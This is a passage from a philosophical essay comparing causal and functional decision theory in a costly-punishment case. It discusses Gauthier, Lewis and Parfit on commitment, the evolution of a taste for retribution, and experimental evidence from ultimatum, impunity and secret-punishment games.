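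Kavka also considers the reverse of the third paradox, in which someone who already has vengeful values may have a duty not to reform. In the theft case, a woman with a grudge against thieves would lose 44.75 if therapy cured her of it before the offender read her disposition. Already having such values is probably more common than choosing to acquire them, since most people get their sense of justice from evolution and upbringing and can at most decide whether to keep it.

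### Whether a rational intention makes the act rational

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), sets out an argument for retaliating that he had defended ten years earlier. In the theft case, the victim would work out before the reading that committing herself to punish gives her −2.75 and not doing so gives her −47.5, so committing is rational. After a theft, she would look back at that reasoning. She should carry out the punishment if the reasoning was sound given what she knew at the time, and if things are as she expected them to be should her threat fail. On this argument she needs no new value, because the rationality of her intention makes the act rational too.

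David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), rejects that last step. Like Kavka, he holds that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are two acts, each to be judged on its own merits. Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis sees no inconsistency, because accepting the policy and rejecting the retaliation are judgements about different acts. He admits that doing what we should may cause us to do something we shouldn't, and calls this sad.

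In a footnote, Lewis offers Gauthier a better argument. To form an intention, a person has to do more than mutter "I shall". She has to implant in herself something that will move her to act, and that would be a desire. Acting on the intention then satisfies a desire she has, so it is instrumentally rational. Lewis replies that if the new desire does not cohere with her others, acting on it is rational only "in a minimal sense", because it does not serve her desires as a whole.

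This reply would count against some ways of acquiring a value for justice more than others. Suppose a pill leaves the victim as selfish as before, except for a craving to hurt whoever robs her next. If she gives up 5 to satisfy the craving, she frustrates nearly everything else she wants. The course changes her view of wrongdoing in general, so punishing a thief fits with how she feels about swindlers and bullies. CDT's formula doesn't distinguish between the two desires. Once either is worth 8 in her utility function, punishing has the higher expected utility, and anyone who wants to discount the craving needs a further rule about which desires belong in that function.

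Lewis describes vengeful people whose desires cohere. He doubts that a man could really love his country if he had no disposition to treat its enemies as his own and to harm them. Lewis thinks vengefulness and loyalty come as a package, and he finds it artificial to despise one part and treasure the other. He does not excuse massive nuclear retaliation, most of which would fall on people who are themselves victims of the enemy. The wish to punish thieves may likewise come as a package with self-respect or loyalty to one's neighbours. If so, the victim might have to acquire more than a justice term for that term to last.

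By 1994, Gauthier no longer accepted his own argument for single threats. His new test is whether carrying out a commitment leaves someone better off than if she had never made it. He applies it to another puzzle of Kavka's, in which a rich scholar will pay a person $1,000,000 tonight if she sincerely intends to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and the money doesn't depend on whether she drinks it. Gauthier says she should drink it, because someone with $1,000,000 and a day's illness is better off than someone who could never form the intention.

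A failed threat does not pass this test. The victim ends up with −55 if she punishes, and would have had −50 at worst if she had never committed to punishing. After the theft, she knows that her commitment did her no good, and Gauthier came to think that a rational person can't disregard this. A follower of FDT who knows the same thing punishes anyway.

Gauthier does allow for threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm that retaliates against competitors who cut prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Suppose the victim will meet twenty offenders who never hear of one another. She can expect one theft and a total loss of 55 if she punishes thieves, but nineteen thefts and a total loss of 950 if she doesn't. Punishing the one thief then passes Gauthier's test. The costly punishment case has only one encounter, so his later theory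 gives the same advice as CDT there, but for a different reason.

MacIntosh (2013) argues that neither of Gauthier's theories succeeds in making assurances or threats rational. He thinks a theory can do this without contradiction only if it makes it rational for the agent to revise her aim first. When forming an intention would clearly advance her present aim, she should adopt a new aim that carrying out the intention would serve. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, she would have to come to care more about keeping promises. He denies that such a revision is irrational or in bad faith. If he is right, a selfish victim who can come to value justice is rationally required to do so. He and Kavka thus both rely on a change of values where Gauthier's first theory relied on the intention alone.

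### Making oneself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier answers an objector who holds this view and who, he says, might be Parfit. The dispute concerns two farmers. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the second's a week later. The second farmer will help with the first harvest only if the first farmer sincerely promises to help him in return. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, feels nothing for his neighbour and will gain nothing by returning the help. If he knows that he is rational, he can't sincerely promise to return it, so each of them harvests alone.

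The objector says that the first farmer should convince himself that returning the help is rational. The argument has three premises:

1. An act is rational only if it best promotes the agent's aim at the time he acts.
2. Getting oneself to hold a belief is rational if holding it best promotes one's aim, whether or not it is true.
3. Believing that he has sufficient reason to return the help would make the first farmer's life go better.

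So he should acquire the belief even though it is false, and returning the help is still irrational. The objector thinks that usefulness doesn't make an irrational act rational, just as it doesn't make a false belief true.

Gauthier rejects the first premise. He thinks a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it recommends and those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On his view, an act is rational if rational deliberation supports it, even when another act would have better results from then on. Gauthier admits that the objector's position is formally consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim, which he thinks is a mistake when another theory avoids this result.

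Gauthier also considers the reply that the first farmer does as well as he can for a rational man who has no affection for his neighbour and doesn't care about keeping his word. He grants that people who cared about these things would do better. But he denies that being rational limits what a person can do in the way that his abilities and character may. A rational person can perform acts that his reasons don't support, but chooses not to. The same objection applies to a defender of CDT who blames the theft victim's losses on her selfishness. She was able to punish, but her theory of what she had reason to do, given her selfish aims, stopped her from being a punisher.

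Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes a criticism of nuclear deterrence on which anyone ready to retaliate must be failing to see that retaliation would be irrational, and so must be irrational herself. This fits the farmer who has talked himself into a false theory of rationality, but not the victim who has taken the course. She knows that punishing the thief will cost her 5 and prevent nothing, and she wants to do it anyway. Acquiring a value therefore avoids an awkward feature of the objector's proposal, because she has no false belief about what is rational and makes no error in her reasoning.

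### Paying for a commitment and paying to cancel it

Followers of CDT will sometimes pay to bind themselves and later pay to be released. In Arbital's example, based on Newcomb's problem, a CDT follower pays $10 before the predictor arrives for a gunman who will shoot her if she takes both boxes. After the predictor leaves, she unexpectedly gets the chance to pay another $10 to send the gunman away, and she takes it. Arbital compares her to someone who pays $1 to throw a switch and then $1 to throw it back. Followers of FDT and related theories would make neither payment, because they never want their later selves to depart from the theory.

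Defenders of CDT can reply that each payment is right when she makes it. Hiring the gunman can cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. By the time she dismisses him, the contents are fixed, and paying $10 to be free to take another $1,000 gains her $990 whatever is in the opaque box. The prediction comes between the two payments, so she isn't merely reversing herself. Similarly, a shopkeeper can reasonably pay to have shutters put up before a storm and pay again to have them taken down afterwards.

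She can still end up with less than if she had done nothing. If the predictor foresaw that she would dismiss the gunman, the opaque box is empty and she leaves with $980 instead of $1,000. But she loses this money only because she didn't expect the second offer. If she had known about it, she would have seen that this gunman was no use to her and looked for one she couldn't dismiss. The example therefore doesn't show that someone could repeatedly take money from her when she knows which offers are coming.

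The critics have a better objection that doesn't depend on any loss. The CDT follower hires the gunman to prevent her later self from doing what CDT will recommend, although her later self will have the same values and will reason correctly. The shopkeeper, by contrast, doesn't put up the shutters to constrain his own later choices. Arbital asks why a rational agent would wish her future self to be irrational. Lewis would answer that the wish and the later act are separate matters, and that an agent does better here if she will act irrationally.

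One might add that any decision theory could give its followers reason to abandon it. If an eccentric paid people to give up FDT, its followers would want to do so, and nobody would think this refuted FDT. But the eccentric, like Upsilon, rewards people for how they decide, and the offender in the theft case does not. In the theft case, followers of CDT still want to change, while followers of FDT do not. Whether this is a defect in CDT depends on whether a theory of rational choice should be one that its followers are glad to follow. Arbital argues that it should, but concedes that a convinced causalist will dismiss the argument.

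The complaint has less force against a follower of CDT who takes the course. She never pays to undo it, because she already values justice by the time undoing it would save her anything. Critics can object only to her initial payment, which she makes for selfish reasons in order to stop being purely selfish. A follower of FDT with the same selfish values would not need to make it.

### Whose values judge the change

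A defender who simply adds a justice term to the victim's utility function could be accused of cheating. The course avoids this charge because the victim chooses the change herself, for reasons based on her original values. A fixed-utility test can include enrolling among the acts available to her. Suppose the course costs 10. A selfish CDT follower who can take it before the reading expects a material payoff of −12.75, while a selfish FDT follower expects −2.75 without it. If the course comes too late or doesn't exist, the CDT follower expects −47.5 and the FDT follower still expects −2.75. If the course were free and available before the reading, both would expect −2.75.

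In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) proposes treating such comparisons as experiments, and attributes much of the disagreement about Newcomb's problem to the choice of what to vary. In the theft case, varying the victim's act after the theft shows that punishing leaves her 5 worse off, while varying her decision theory before the reading shows that FDT leaves her 44.75 better off. Both results are causal, and the dispute is over which of them bears on rationality.

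The course changes her aims instead, and Greene holds that decision theory is not concerned with whether ultimate aims are rational. He compares decision theorists to pharmacists, who test how well a drug works but don't decide what counts as a cure. By this standard, her original aims should determine whether the course worked. By those aims, it works well for selfish followers of CDT who take it in time, but it helps them by replacing the aims that CDT served badly.

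The original victim can't choose to acquire a value for justice in time to influence the offender, because the costly punishment case excludes binding arrangements, and a lasting change of values made for that purpose is one. A defender of causal decision theory who offers her this choice doesn't change the values she starts with, but does add an option that the case excludes.

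## Why people punish at a cost

People often pay to punish strangers who have treated them badly, and there are two possible explanations. According to the value explanation, people want wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake, and they pay for this as they would for anything else they want. According to the policy explanation, they want only ordinary things such as money and safety, but they take account of others' predictions about their behavior when they choose. A defender of CDT who says that real victims have a justice term in their utility functions is relying on the value explanation.

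### SilasBarta's argument and Perplexed's reply

A writer called SilasBarta defended the policy explanation in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*. In the essay's one-cent version of Parfit's Hitchhiker, the rescuer is a superbeing called Omega that saves only travellers who would pay, so every survivor is someone who pays. SilasBarta calls such a situation a Parfitian filter. He labels the two explanations of the payment as follows:

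- Theory 1a: The survivor's utility function gives weight to Omega's gains as well as her own.
- Theory 1b: The survivor values only her own gains, but she can use only decision theories that get people through the filter.

SilasBarta claims that the two theories are observationally equivalent, meaning that nothing the survivor does could show which is correct. He prefers theory 1b because it assumes less about what she values. Theory 1b also assumes a limit on her decision theory, but he says in a footnote that both theories must assume this limit, so it doesn't count against theory 1b.

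He applies the same argument to parents, with natural selection in Omega's place, and to prisoners who refuse to betray an accomplice. In each case, he thinks a purely self-interested agent with a good decision theory would act as a caring person does. He does not deny that people care about their friends.

SilasBarta builds on Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. Drescher argues that an act can be a means to an end without causing it, as when taking one box in Newcomb's problem is a means to the million. He thinks people respond to such connections without recognising them, which is why even those who take both boxes may feel drawn to taking one. They tend to think instead that others simply deserve to be treated well or, in retribution, badly. On this account, a victim's feeling that a thief deserves to suffer is her response to the fact that punishers fare better.

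SilasBarta uses this idea to defend people who can't justify their moral judgements. Joshua Greene's dissertation reviews experiments in which people kept condemning an act after the experimenters had removed every bad consequence from the story. Greene considered this poor reasoning. SilasBarta replies that the best choice sometimes causes no future benefit, so people may be right to stand by a judgement even if they can't point to a benefit.

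The commenter Perplexed preferred to assume that natural selection gave people a rational or nearly rational decision theory and then adjusted their utility functions. On this view, selection also made people bad liars and averse to breaking promises. The driver can therefore see that the traveller means to pay, and she pays because breaking her promise would be worse for her than losing the money. Perplexed also thought that parents care for their children because the children's welfare is part of the parents' own utility. Schwarz later gave much the same answer to the evolutionary argument against CDT.

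### Are the two theories equivalent?

Theories 1a and 1b predict the same payment to Omega. Their counterparts in the theft case, Cora with her justice term and Paula with her policy, also act the same way as long as the thief responds to his prediction. But only Cora punishes a thief who would have stolen whatever he predicted. The theories are therefore not equivalent if theory 1b describes someone like Paula.

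Theory 1b requires only a decision theory that gets people through the filter, so it could also describe someone with a built-in rule to punish thieves, who would get through the theft case as well as Paula. She would punish every thief, including those who predict nothing, so nobody could tell her from Cora by her punishments. She wouldn't consider anyone's predictions when she chose. If she felt the rule as an urge to hurt thieves, and gave it up when punishing did her too much harm, there would be little reason to deny that she valued hurting them.

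The appeal to simplicity is no stronger. The filter removes everyone who wouldn't pay, whether because of their values or their decision theory. If we assume that survivors follow CDT, we can infer that they have some value that makes them pay, and if we assume that they are selfish, we can infer that they have an unusual decision theory. Theory 1a adds a term to the utility function, while theory 1b changes the decision theory. Evolved animals already want food, warmth and company, so one more desire is not a large assumption. SilasBarta himself says that selection removed parents without enough "built-in desire" to care for their children, which is close to saying that the survivors value their children's welfare.

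### How selection could favour a taste for punishing

Selection may have preserved the taste for punishing thieves, even when punishing leaves the victim worse off, because it deters theft. A thief who knows that an angry victim will punish him even at a loss to herself leaves her alone. The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer both argued in 1987 that emotions such as anger can benefit the people who have them by making their threats credible. Frank developed the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason*, drawing on Thomas Schelling's work on commitment.

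Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that biologists have neglected commitment as a mechanism. Behaving unselfishly lowers an individual's fitness, but being committed to behaving that way can raise it, because others then treat her differently. The mechanism requires neither repeated meetings nor kinship. It also explains behaviour that models of cooperation explain badly, such as rejecting an unfair offer, which is hard to call cooperation because it leaves both sides with less. They add that commitment can evolve even when it harms the group, and they count vengefulness among its likely products.

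Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari's indirect evolutionary approach models how such preferences evolve. *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* applies it to fairness. In this approach, people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Suppose that every victim in the theft case follows CDT, and that some assign a penalty of 8 to unpunished thefts. If the offender reads victims with 95 percent accuracy, victims with the penalty have an expected material payoff of −2.75, compared with −47.5 for the others, so the penalty spreads.

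The value spreads only while punishers make up between about 2.6 and 90.5 percent of victims, the range in which the offender acts on his reading of the victim. Above that range, the penalty brings no further advantage. Below it, a victim with the penalty loses 5 more than one without it, so a single mutant would do worse than her neighbours. To start spreading, the value must reach 2.6 percent some other way, such as by chance in a small population, or offenders must read people better. At 99 percent accuracy, the lower limit falls to about 0.5 percent.

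If the offender can't tell which victims would punish him, he steals from everyone when punishers make up less than a third of the population, and from no one when they make up more. Below a third, punishers lose 5 more than others and die out. Above a third, they never have to punish, so they lose nothing by being willing to. Brian Skyrms found something similar in his models of the ultimatum game, where strategies that reject low offers can survive if the population starts with a suitable mixture. But in the theft case, if a few thieves steal by mistake, punishers lose slightly more than everyone else, and their share falls until it drops below a third and the stealing resumes.

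Visibility matters because it lets a victim benefit from her own disposition to punish. If others can't see that disposition, their willingness to punish protects her as much as it protects them, and she does better by leaving the punishing to them. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that commitment can't evolve unless others know who is committed.

The disposition must also be hard to fake. Suppose a mimic looks exactly like a punisher but lets thefts pass. The offender misreads her 5 percent of the time, so her expected payoff is 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5, which is 0.25 higher than a real punisher's. Mimics would spread unless faking lowered their payoff by more than 0.25 per encounter, and as they became more common, thieves would have less reason to fear an angry face.

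None of this shows whether people resemble Cora or Paula, because selection favours anyone whom offenders can recognise as willing to punish, whatever her reasons. Güth and Yaari's approach produces a taste for punishing because it assumes people act on their preferences, while SilasBarta reaches the opposite result by assuming survivors are selfish.

Cora's simple taste for punishing may give her a slight advantage over Paula. Paula saves 5 whenever she meets a thief who steals regardless, provided that she can recognise him. If one thief in ten is like this, she saves an average of 0.5 per encounter. Cora would do better if Paula lost more than that through the time and mistakes involved in working out what each thief had predicted. Paula's leniency would also give thieves a reason to pretend that they had predicted nothing.

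Selection can also act on what people learn from each other. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had successive groups of ten students play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund and punish those who didn't. Each group either received written advice from the previous group or included some of its members, and later groups became better at coordinating their punishment. This shows that a practice of punishing can spread through teaching. But the players may not have valued punishing for itself, since each group played ten rounds and punishment could change how its members behaved in later ones.

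### Dividing ten dollars

Much of the evidence on costly punishment comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and if the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. A selfish responder who follows CDT accepts any positive offer. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* reports that responders in Western countries reject offers below 20 percent about half the time and almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. Both the value explanation and the policy explanation can account for the rejections.

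Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function in 1999 for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For a responder who receives s dollars, where s is at most 5, it is:

U(s) = s − α × (10 − 2s)

The term in brackets is the amount by which the proposer's share exceeds hers, and α is the weight she gives to getting less than the proposer. If α is 1, accepting is worth 3s − 10. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so under CDT she rejects any offer below $3.33.

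Arbital describes a different rule, which Yudkowsky suggested informally for agents who follow logical decision theory, the family of theories to which FDT belongs. A responder who considers $5 fair accepts a lower offer of q dollars with this probability:

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

An offer of $4 then has an 83 percent chance of being accepted, so the proposer can expect 0.83 × $6 = $4.98. If he offers $5, he gets $5 for certain. The responder rejects low offers just often enough that the proposer never gains by making one. She doesn't reject all of them, because two people with slightly different ideas of fairness would then often end up with nothing.

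| Offer | Inequality-averse responder with weight 1 | Acceptance under Yudkowsky's rule | Proposer's expected gain under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Accepts (utility 5) | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | Accepts (utility 2) | 83% | $4.98 |
| $3 | Rejects (−1 against 0) | 71% | $4.97 |
| $2 | Rejects (−4 against 0) | 62% | $4.96 |
| $1 | Rejects (−7 against 0) | 55% | $4.95 |

The expected gains use acceptance rates to the nearest percent.

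Yudkowsky's rule is close to the observed rejection rate for very low offers, but it prescribes rejecting $4 more often than people do. An inequality-averse responder with a weight of 1 accepts $4, as most people do, but rejects every offer of $3 or less. This doesn't show that either explanation is wrong, because people may differ in how much they dislike being behind. A responder rejects $1 if her weight is above 1/8, $2 if it is above 1/3, $3 if it is above 3/4 and $4 if it is above 2. If 45, 38, 29 and 17 percent of people exceeded these four weights, a population of inequality-averse responders would reject each offer as often as Yudkowsky's rule prescribes, so rejection rates across a population can't show which explanation is right.

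Anyone who explains rejections as a policy also has to explain where the figure of $5 comes from. Arbital concedes that nobody has derived a fair share from logical decision theory alone. It adds that a responder who followed that theory would reject every offer below $9 if she knew that the proposer followed CDT and was certain what kind of agent she was. Real proposers have no such certainty, so it isn't surprising that people settle for less. But the policy explanation still needs an account of fairness, much as an explanation based on a value does.

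Changing the circumstances of the offer is more informative. The next table compares three responders who are each offered $2 out of $10. The first dislikes inequality and gives it a weight of 1. The second wants to punish people who treat her unfairly and values doing so at more than $2. The third cares only about money but follows the best policy.

| Circumstances | Dislikes inequality | Wants to punish unfairness | Follows the best policy |
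|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery set the split | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| The proposer keeps his $8 even if she rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The proposer didn't know that anyone could reject | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| She receives the same offer many times from different proposers | Always rejects | Always rejects | Sometimes accepts |

The last row assumes that the best policy is something like Yudkowsky's rule. Only the last two rows distinguish a value for punishing from a policy.

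### Chance offers and harmless rejections

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount compared offers chosen by a proposer with offers set by chance. People were willing to accept less when chance had set the split. Similarly, *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that responders reject low offers significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. Dislike of inequality can't explain Blount's result, because a split is equally unequal whoever chose it. The result fits both a wish to punish unfair people and a policy of discouraging them.

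In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her share, but the proposer keeps his. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, compared this game with the ultimatum game in ten sessions of 14 to 18 people. Players were paired anonymously, and the proposer offered either an equal split or 80 percent for himself and 20 percent for the responder. Only the responder knew which game they were playing, so proposers couldn't make greedier offers in the impunity game. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

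They also reported more anger in the impunity game, where they rejected offers less often. In a subgroup whose facial muscle activity the researchers measured, frowning at an unfair offer didn't predict rejecting it. These results count against the idea that anger simply overrides people's judgement of what rejecting will achieve, but not against Frank's broader idea, since an emotion that moves people to act only when they can hurt the offender would still make their threats credible.

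Other experiments have found many more harmless rejections. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009) report that 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. The impunity game rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection. A later study, *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*, also found rejections in private, though fewer than in public.

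The conflict may be due to the experiments' designs. Buskens and colleagues point out that some earlier studies showed responders only unfair offers or fixed the number of unfair offers in advance, which could have made responders doubt that their choices affected a real proposer. But if the higher figures are right, neither a taste for punishing nor a policy of deterrence explains these rejections, because a responder who gives up her share in private harms only herself. She may not want to take part in an unfair deal. CDT could take that value into account too, but having it wouldn't protect her from a thief who cares only about what happens to him.

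### Punishment the offender never learns of

In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published a study of people who paid to punish strangers for contributing too little to a common fund. Group members changed between rounds, so a punisher would not meet the same offender again. Researchers call such punishment altruistic because the benefits go to others if the offender behaves better afterwards. But the offenders knew that someone had punished them and could guess why, so a punisher might have been trying to get them to contribute more for the benefit of their later groups.

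Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, removed this possibility by keeping the punishment secret. They studied 111 young men in Zurich. Each participant and a bystander started with 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the entrusted money by a number between 2 and 6. The trustee then returned none, a quarter or half of one player's money, while a computer decided how much the other got back. The participant then received another 5 francs, which he could keep or spend on punishing the trustee, who lost two francs for every franc spent.

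Each man played 54 of these games with different partners, and the experimenters paid out one at random. In the open games, the trustee would receive a letter telling him whether the punisher had reduced his payment. In the hidden games, he would never find out, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much he had originally received. The punishers had to pass a quiz on this difference.

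The men punished unfair trustees more than fair ones even in hidden games, both when the trustee had cheated them and when he had cheated the bystander. They also punished more when the trustee had chosen an unfair return than when a computer had returned the same amount. Dislike of inequality would not explain that difference. They punished more often and more heavily in the open games, so they also cared whether the trustee found out.

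This is good evidence against ordinary deterrence, but it doesn't rule out the policy explanation. A trustee can expect punishment beforehand even if it is hidden afterwards. If trustees return more money because they think people punish in secret, being such a person could be advantageous, just as it is in the theft case. The punishers were anonymous, so trustees couldn't read them individually, and any benefit would have to come from what trustees expected of people in general. A player as careful as Paula would probably have kept her money, but the experiment can't rule out that some players followed a cruder version of her policy.

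Asking the men about their motives didn't settle why they punished. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence at 3.06 on average and retribution at only 1.75. Those who said they cared about deterrence did increase their spending more when punishment was open. But how much they said they cared about retribution was unrelated to how much they spent on it. They may not have known their own motives, or they may have been reluctant to admit them. Brain scans don't settle the question either. Areas linked to reward are active when people punish, but Crockett and colleagues note that the same areas respond to expected future benefits.

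### Punishment the offender could not have foreseen

An experiment with a different purpose comes closer to separating Cora from Paula. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, recruited 1,959 people online and paired most of them. One member of each pair divided 50 small tasks between the two, and each would receive $1.50 for the work. This person could choose to do only 5 or 10 of the tasks, but the partner saw the unfair division without knowing about the restriction. The partner then learned that each of them would get a surprise bonus of $1, and that she could reduce the other person's bonus by 50 or 90 cents at no cost to herself.

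In one version, the offender would never learn that anyone had reduced his bonus. He had also divided the work before he knew there would be a bonus, so he couldn't have been responding to a prediction of what his partner would do with it. Someone carefully following the best policy would therefore have had no reason to reduce the bonus, but 63 percent of partners did, and 43 percent took the full 90 cents.

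But these punishments were free, so they don't show that people would pay to punish. The partners also faced at least four times as much work for the same money, and some may have wanted to reduce this inequality. Crockett and colleagues made punishers pay and controlled for dislike of inequality, but the offenders in their study may have expected punishment. A decisive experiment would combine the two designs. An offender would act before anyone knew that punishment was possible, and his victim could then pay to punish him in secret. If she paid more to punish an offender who had chosen to treat her badly than to punish one whose choice a computer had made, then deterrence, prediction and dislike of inequality would not explain the difference.

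Molnar and colleagues wanted to find out whether punishers care what the offender understands. They varied the message that went with the 50-cent reduction, while the 90-cent reduction always remained secret. Of the 805 partners they analysed, the following shares chose 50 cents:

| Message with the 50-cent reduction | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Your bonus has gone down by 50 cents | 26% |
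| The same, because you were unfair | 41% |
| The same, and your partner decided on it | 34% |

The explanation mainly attracted people who would otherwise have taken 90 cents from the offender. They took 40 cents less so that he would know why he was being punished. Some of them may have hoped to improve him, since people who thought the message would make him treat others better were more likely to choose it. But allowing for this belief reduced the effect of the explanation only from 15 percentage points to 12.4.

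Molnar and colleagues report very little evidence of "pure retributive preferences", which seems to contradict Crockett and colleagues, but the two groups define retribution differently. Crockett and colleagues include wanting to reduce a wrongdoer's payoff. Molnar and colleagues classify that as a concern for fair distribution, and count only wanting him to feel bad as retribution. Telling the wrongdoer only that he had lost money raised the share from 20 to 26 percent, which could easily be chance. The 63 percent who reduced a bonus in secret would count as retributive under Crockett and colleagues' definition.

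These results suggest that a justice term of a fixed size is too simple. A victim might value punishing the thief at 8 if he will learn why and at 4 if he won't. If punishing him costs her 5, she would do it openly but not in secret. A victim who can tell the thief what she thinks of him may also need less punishment to be satisfied. Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser found in 2005 that responders in the ultimatum game rejected unfair offers less often if they could send the proposer a message about how they felt.

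### Whether people are punishing injustice

Punishers seem to care about wrongdoing itself, as they would if they valued justice, and not only about whether someone stands out. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) tested this in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, using a prisoner's dilemma in which most partners either cooperated or defected. If people only disliked those who stood out, they would punish cooperators in the minority as readily as defectors in the minority. Instead, they were much more likely to punish defectors when cooperation was normal than to punish cooperators when defection was normal.

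Crockett and colleagues' results for bystanders support the same conclusion. Even in secret, the men paid to punish trustees for cheating a stranger, so they were not avenging themselves. However, they spent less than when they were the victims, and there was weaker evidence that they spent more on punishing unfair trustees than fair ones. Most people's value for justice is probably mixed with resentment on their own behalf.

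A person's willingness to punish is not enough to show that she values justice. According to the review *Punishment*, people who contributed nothing in a one-shot game punished others just as much as cooperators did. Some of them may value justice only when they are not the ones breaking the rules, while others may enjoy having more than everyone else.

Interest in reforming offenders doesn't seem to be the main motive either. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which four players could each contribute up to €4 to a common fund and then pay to punish one another. Some groups knew they would later hear whether the other players regretted their contributions and how those players would behave in future. Among the 203 people who had understood the rules, this made no detectable difference to how much they spent on punishing. But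 someone can hope to reform an offender without expecting to hear whether it worked, so the result is only weak evidence that punishers don't care about reform.

Together, the experiments make it very likely that many people value punishing wrongdoers for its own sake, at least when the wrongdoer will know why. The policy explanation may still describe how this value evolved, and some people may also follow such a policy. A defender of CDT can therefore say that a justice term belongs in many real victims' utility functions, but the term may be small or absent in others. In Buskens and colleagues' experiment, responders accepted two thirds of the unfair offers even though they could have punished the proposer by giving up a fifth of the money. Evidence about people who value justice can't show whether CDT is right about what a victim without that value should do.

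## Whether declining to punish is a mistake at all

Giving the victim a value for justice, or a chance to acquire one, is worth the trouble only if CDT's advice to the original victim was bad. The main argument that it was bad appeals to results:

1. Of two theories that serve the same goals, the better one is the one whose followers fare better.
2. In the costly punishment case, selfish followers of FDT expect to lose 2.75, and selfish followers of CDT expect to lose 47.5.
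3. So CDT is the worse theory in this case.

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case for FDT mainly on an argument of this kind. They say that people who follow FDT get more of what they want, so everyone, whatever their own theory, could agree it would be great news that a beloved daughter follows it. They would find it strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from their children because reading them might make the children do worse.

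The argument would fail if punishers were merely lucky. In a standard example of such luck, a lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer. Non-smokers live longer, but giving up smoking wouldn't help anyone, because smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish such cases from Newcomb's problem by asking whether a follower of CDT would bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes a prediction, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, however early she could do it. The theft case resembles Newcomb's problem in this respect, since the victim would pay up to 44.75 to become a punisher before the offender reads her, so punishers owe their better results to their disposition.

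### Fair and unfair cases

Success in a single case is weak evidence for a theory, because anyone can rig a case against any theory, as in Upsilon's contest for people who choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves, or would behave, in that problem, not on the theory she follows. The theft case seems to be fair in this sense.

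Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they admit that they can't define fairness precisely. In one of their examples of the difficulty, someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT follower. The punishment depends only on how people act, yet the FDT follower always loses because she always matches her copy, while a CDT follower may escape. The natural remedy is to have the CDT follower play against a copy of herself instead, but they have no general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

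Schwarz objected in his referee report that the word "depends" in the fairness condition is also ambiguous. A defender of CDT can say that the theft case isn't fair because the victim's outcome depends partly on the offender's decision to steal, which she can no longer affect when she acts. FDT treats the theft as depending on her response, which would make the case fair, but a causalist denies that dependence.

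Schwarz later added a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but those who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would have taken both get $1,001,000. He can't see why this demon is less fair than the original one, since each rewards a disposition.

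The theft case has a similar counterpart, in which a benefactor gives 50 to anyone he expects to let a theft go unpunished, and he is right 95 percent of the time. Someone who meets the thief once and the benefactor once can expect −47.5 + 47.5 = 0 if she is not a punisher, and −2.75 + 2.5 = −0.25 if she is, so punishers no longer have an advantage.

Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the benefactor, because his gift depends on what a person would do in a different situation. That is reasonable if the aim is to test advice about thefts, but a parent who wants her daughter to have a good life should count gifts too. The reader who told Schwarz that problems like Newcomb's are common added that vengeful demons are rare. That answers Newcomb's Revenge well, but it works less well for the benefactor, since plenty of people would rather help someone forgiving. FDT has a better answer, because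 a follower who knew about the benefactor would count his gift among the things that depend on her response to thefts, and so would not punish them. She would lose out only if she did not expect him, in which case her beliefs were inaccurate.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Defenders of CDT have faced the argument from results for as long as the theory has existed. People who took one box in Newcomb's problem asked them, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978, and David Lewis used the question as the title of a paper in 1981. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their answer as a complaint that such problems unfairly punish rational behaviour.

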